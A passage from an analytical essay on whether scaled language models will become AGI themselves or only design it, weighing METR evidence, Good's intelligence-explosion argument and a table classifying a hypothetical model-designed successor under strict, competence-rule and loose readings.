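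All this slightly favours the narrow thesis, because AI research is demanding intellectual work and language models are doing a growing part of it. If the probability of a speed-up this large is 0.6 under the narrow thesis and 0.45 under broad-only, observing it adds a little over one deciban of evidence for the narrow thesis. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which language models do best. Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools, like the software libraries programmers already use, and to play no larger part in finding the next paradigm. Agents that complete 46% of short research tasks unaided are already more than a library, but people still choose the tasks, so the figures don't yet refute his prediction.

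### If a language model designs its own successor

In 1964, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. jefftk (2026) quotes the passage in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* and notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now estimates that such an explosion will start in 2027.

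Suppose a language model in 2028 does nearly all of a lab's research and designs a new system, which becomes the first AGI. Which thesis this supports depends on how the new system learns and on how strictly we read the narrow thesis.

| The successor | Strict reading | Competence rule | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger transformer with the same training | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| A new architecture that learns mostly from human text | Broad-only | Narrow | Narrow |
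| A network that learns from its own experience by known methods | Broad-only | Broad-only | Arguably narrow |
| A system with a learning rule unknown in 2026 | New ideas | New ideas | Arguably narrow |

Under the strict reading, a system with any real redesign no longer counts as a scaled language model. The loose reading covers any system developed from a pretrained language model, arguably including a successor that the model designed.

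The loose reading leads to a contradiction when the successor uses an unknown learning rule. The successor would support the narrow thesis, which entails that known deep learning methods can reach AGI, even though the AGI itself ran on an idea from outside those methods. The contradiction arises because "reach" can mean either becoming an AGI or inventing one. A language model that designs a new learning rule wouldn't make that rule part of the language-model recipe, just as human engineers who build an AGI don't show that human brains are a kind of deep learning. The competence rule avoids this mistake because it depends on where the successor's own skill comes from.

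The language model of 2028 may also have been AGI before it invented its successor. If it could do the whole range of human intellectual work, the narrow thesis was true, whatever the successor turned out to be. If it was excellent at AI research but very poor at negotiation or running a company, it wasn't AGI, and only the successor counts. Its developers could settle this by testing the older model on a broad range of work before they retire it, although a lab racing its competitors would have little reason to take the time.

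The distinction matters less to someone who only wants to know when AGI will arrive. An investor who bet that scaling language models would lead to AGI would be right in every row of the table, but someone who said that a scaled language model would itself be the AGI could be wrong in the last two.
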